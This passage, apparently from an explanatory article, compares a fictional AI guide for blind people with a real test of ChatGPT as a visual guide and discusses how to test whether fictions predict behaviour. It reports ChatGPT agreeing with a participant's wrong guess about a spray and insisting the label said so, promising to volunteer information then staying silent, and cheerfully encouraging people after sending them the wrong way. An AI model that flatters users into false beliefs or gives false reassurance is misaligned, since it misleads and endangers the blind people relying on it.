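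One blind man in Korea had wanted AI to help people make the best use of the sight they have. ChatGPT did something close to this in the test. When a woman with low vision couldn't make out a pair of glass doors and asked for another landmark, it told her to head for a bright area. She reached the entrance by following the light and listening for people coming in.

The biggest difference was in when the AI spoke. The fictional guide volunteered information about stairs and signs. ChatGPT said it would do the same but then stayed silent. One man slowly turned a spice bottle all the way round while waiting for it to say when it could see the label. A woman asked 18 times whether it could see the umbrella. A listener would have had trouble predicting this silence, because both speakers in an audio dialogue have to take their turns. A scriptwriter could have included a long silence while the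 tourist walked past the entrance, but only after thinking of that failure.

ChatGPT also responded as if people could see. It asked a blind participant whether she could read a label and advised another to ask someone nearby. When a participant wrongly suggested that a grapefruit spray was peppermint citrus, it agreed and then insisted that this was printed on the label. Its cheerfulness could mislead people too. The fictional guide was encouraging but always gave correct directions, whereas ChatGPT kept encouraging people after sending them the wrong way. One participant worried about hearing "you're almost there" just before stepping off an edge.

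Neither study settles whether people will become too dependent on such guides, as many Korean participants feared. Two hours of use was too little for anyone to become dependent on an unreliable tool. The feature Chang and colleagues tested is also two years old, and some of its failures may no longer occur. Better directions could make the fear of dependence more relevant, because people would have more reason to put away their canes.

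### What a proper test would require

These comparisons can suggest where a fiction helped, but they don't test whether it did. Kiro's focus group consisted of five car owners, while Feng's team looked for people who already had a lasting relationship with an AI, so its ten participants were unlikely to include anyone who had tried a companion and disliked it. A puck on a key ring is also a different product from software that can send emails and edit files. The Korean participants imagined a nearly perfect guide about ten years ahead, while the Americans used an early one that its makers had not designed specifically for blind people. When their reactions differ, the reason might be the country, the participants, the product or the difference between imagining something and using it.

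Matches are also easy to find afterwards, because a set of interviews about a fiction contains dozens of hopes and worries, and some will resemble what users of any later product report. People notice the misses less, and if a fear hasn't come true, they can always say it needs more time.

To test properly whether the reactions predicted behaviour, Choi's team could give the same 14 Korean participants a current AI guide for several months and record where they took it. The researchers would first have to write down their predictions based on the original interviews, including how many people would travel alone and which tasks they would not trust the guide with. Another group who had never heard the dialogues could make the same predictions about themselves from a plain description. If the people who had heard about the museum in Paris predicted their own behaviour no better, the recording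 would not have improved the forecast, even if it had led to a much better conversation.
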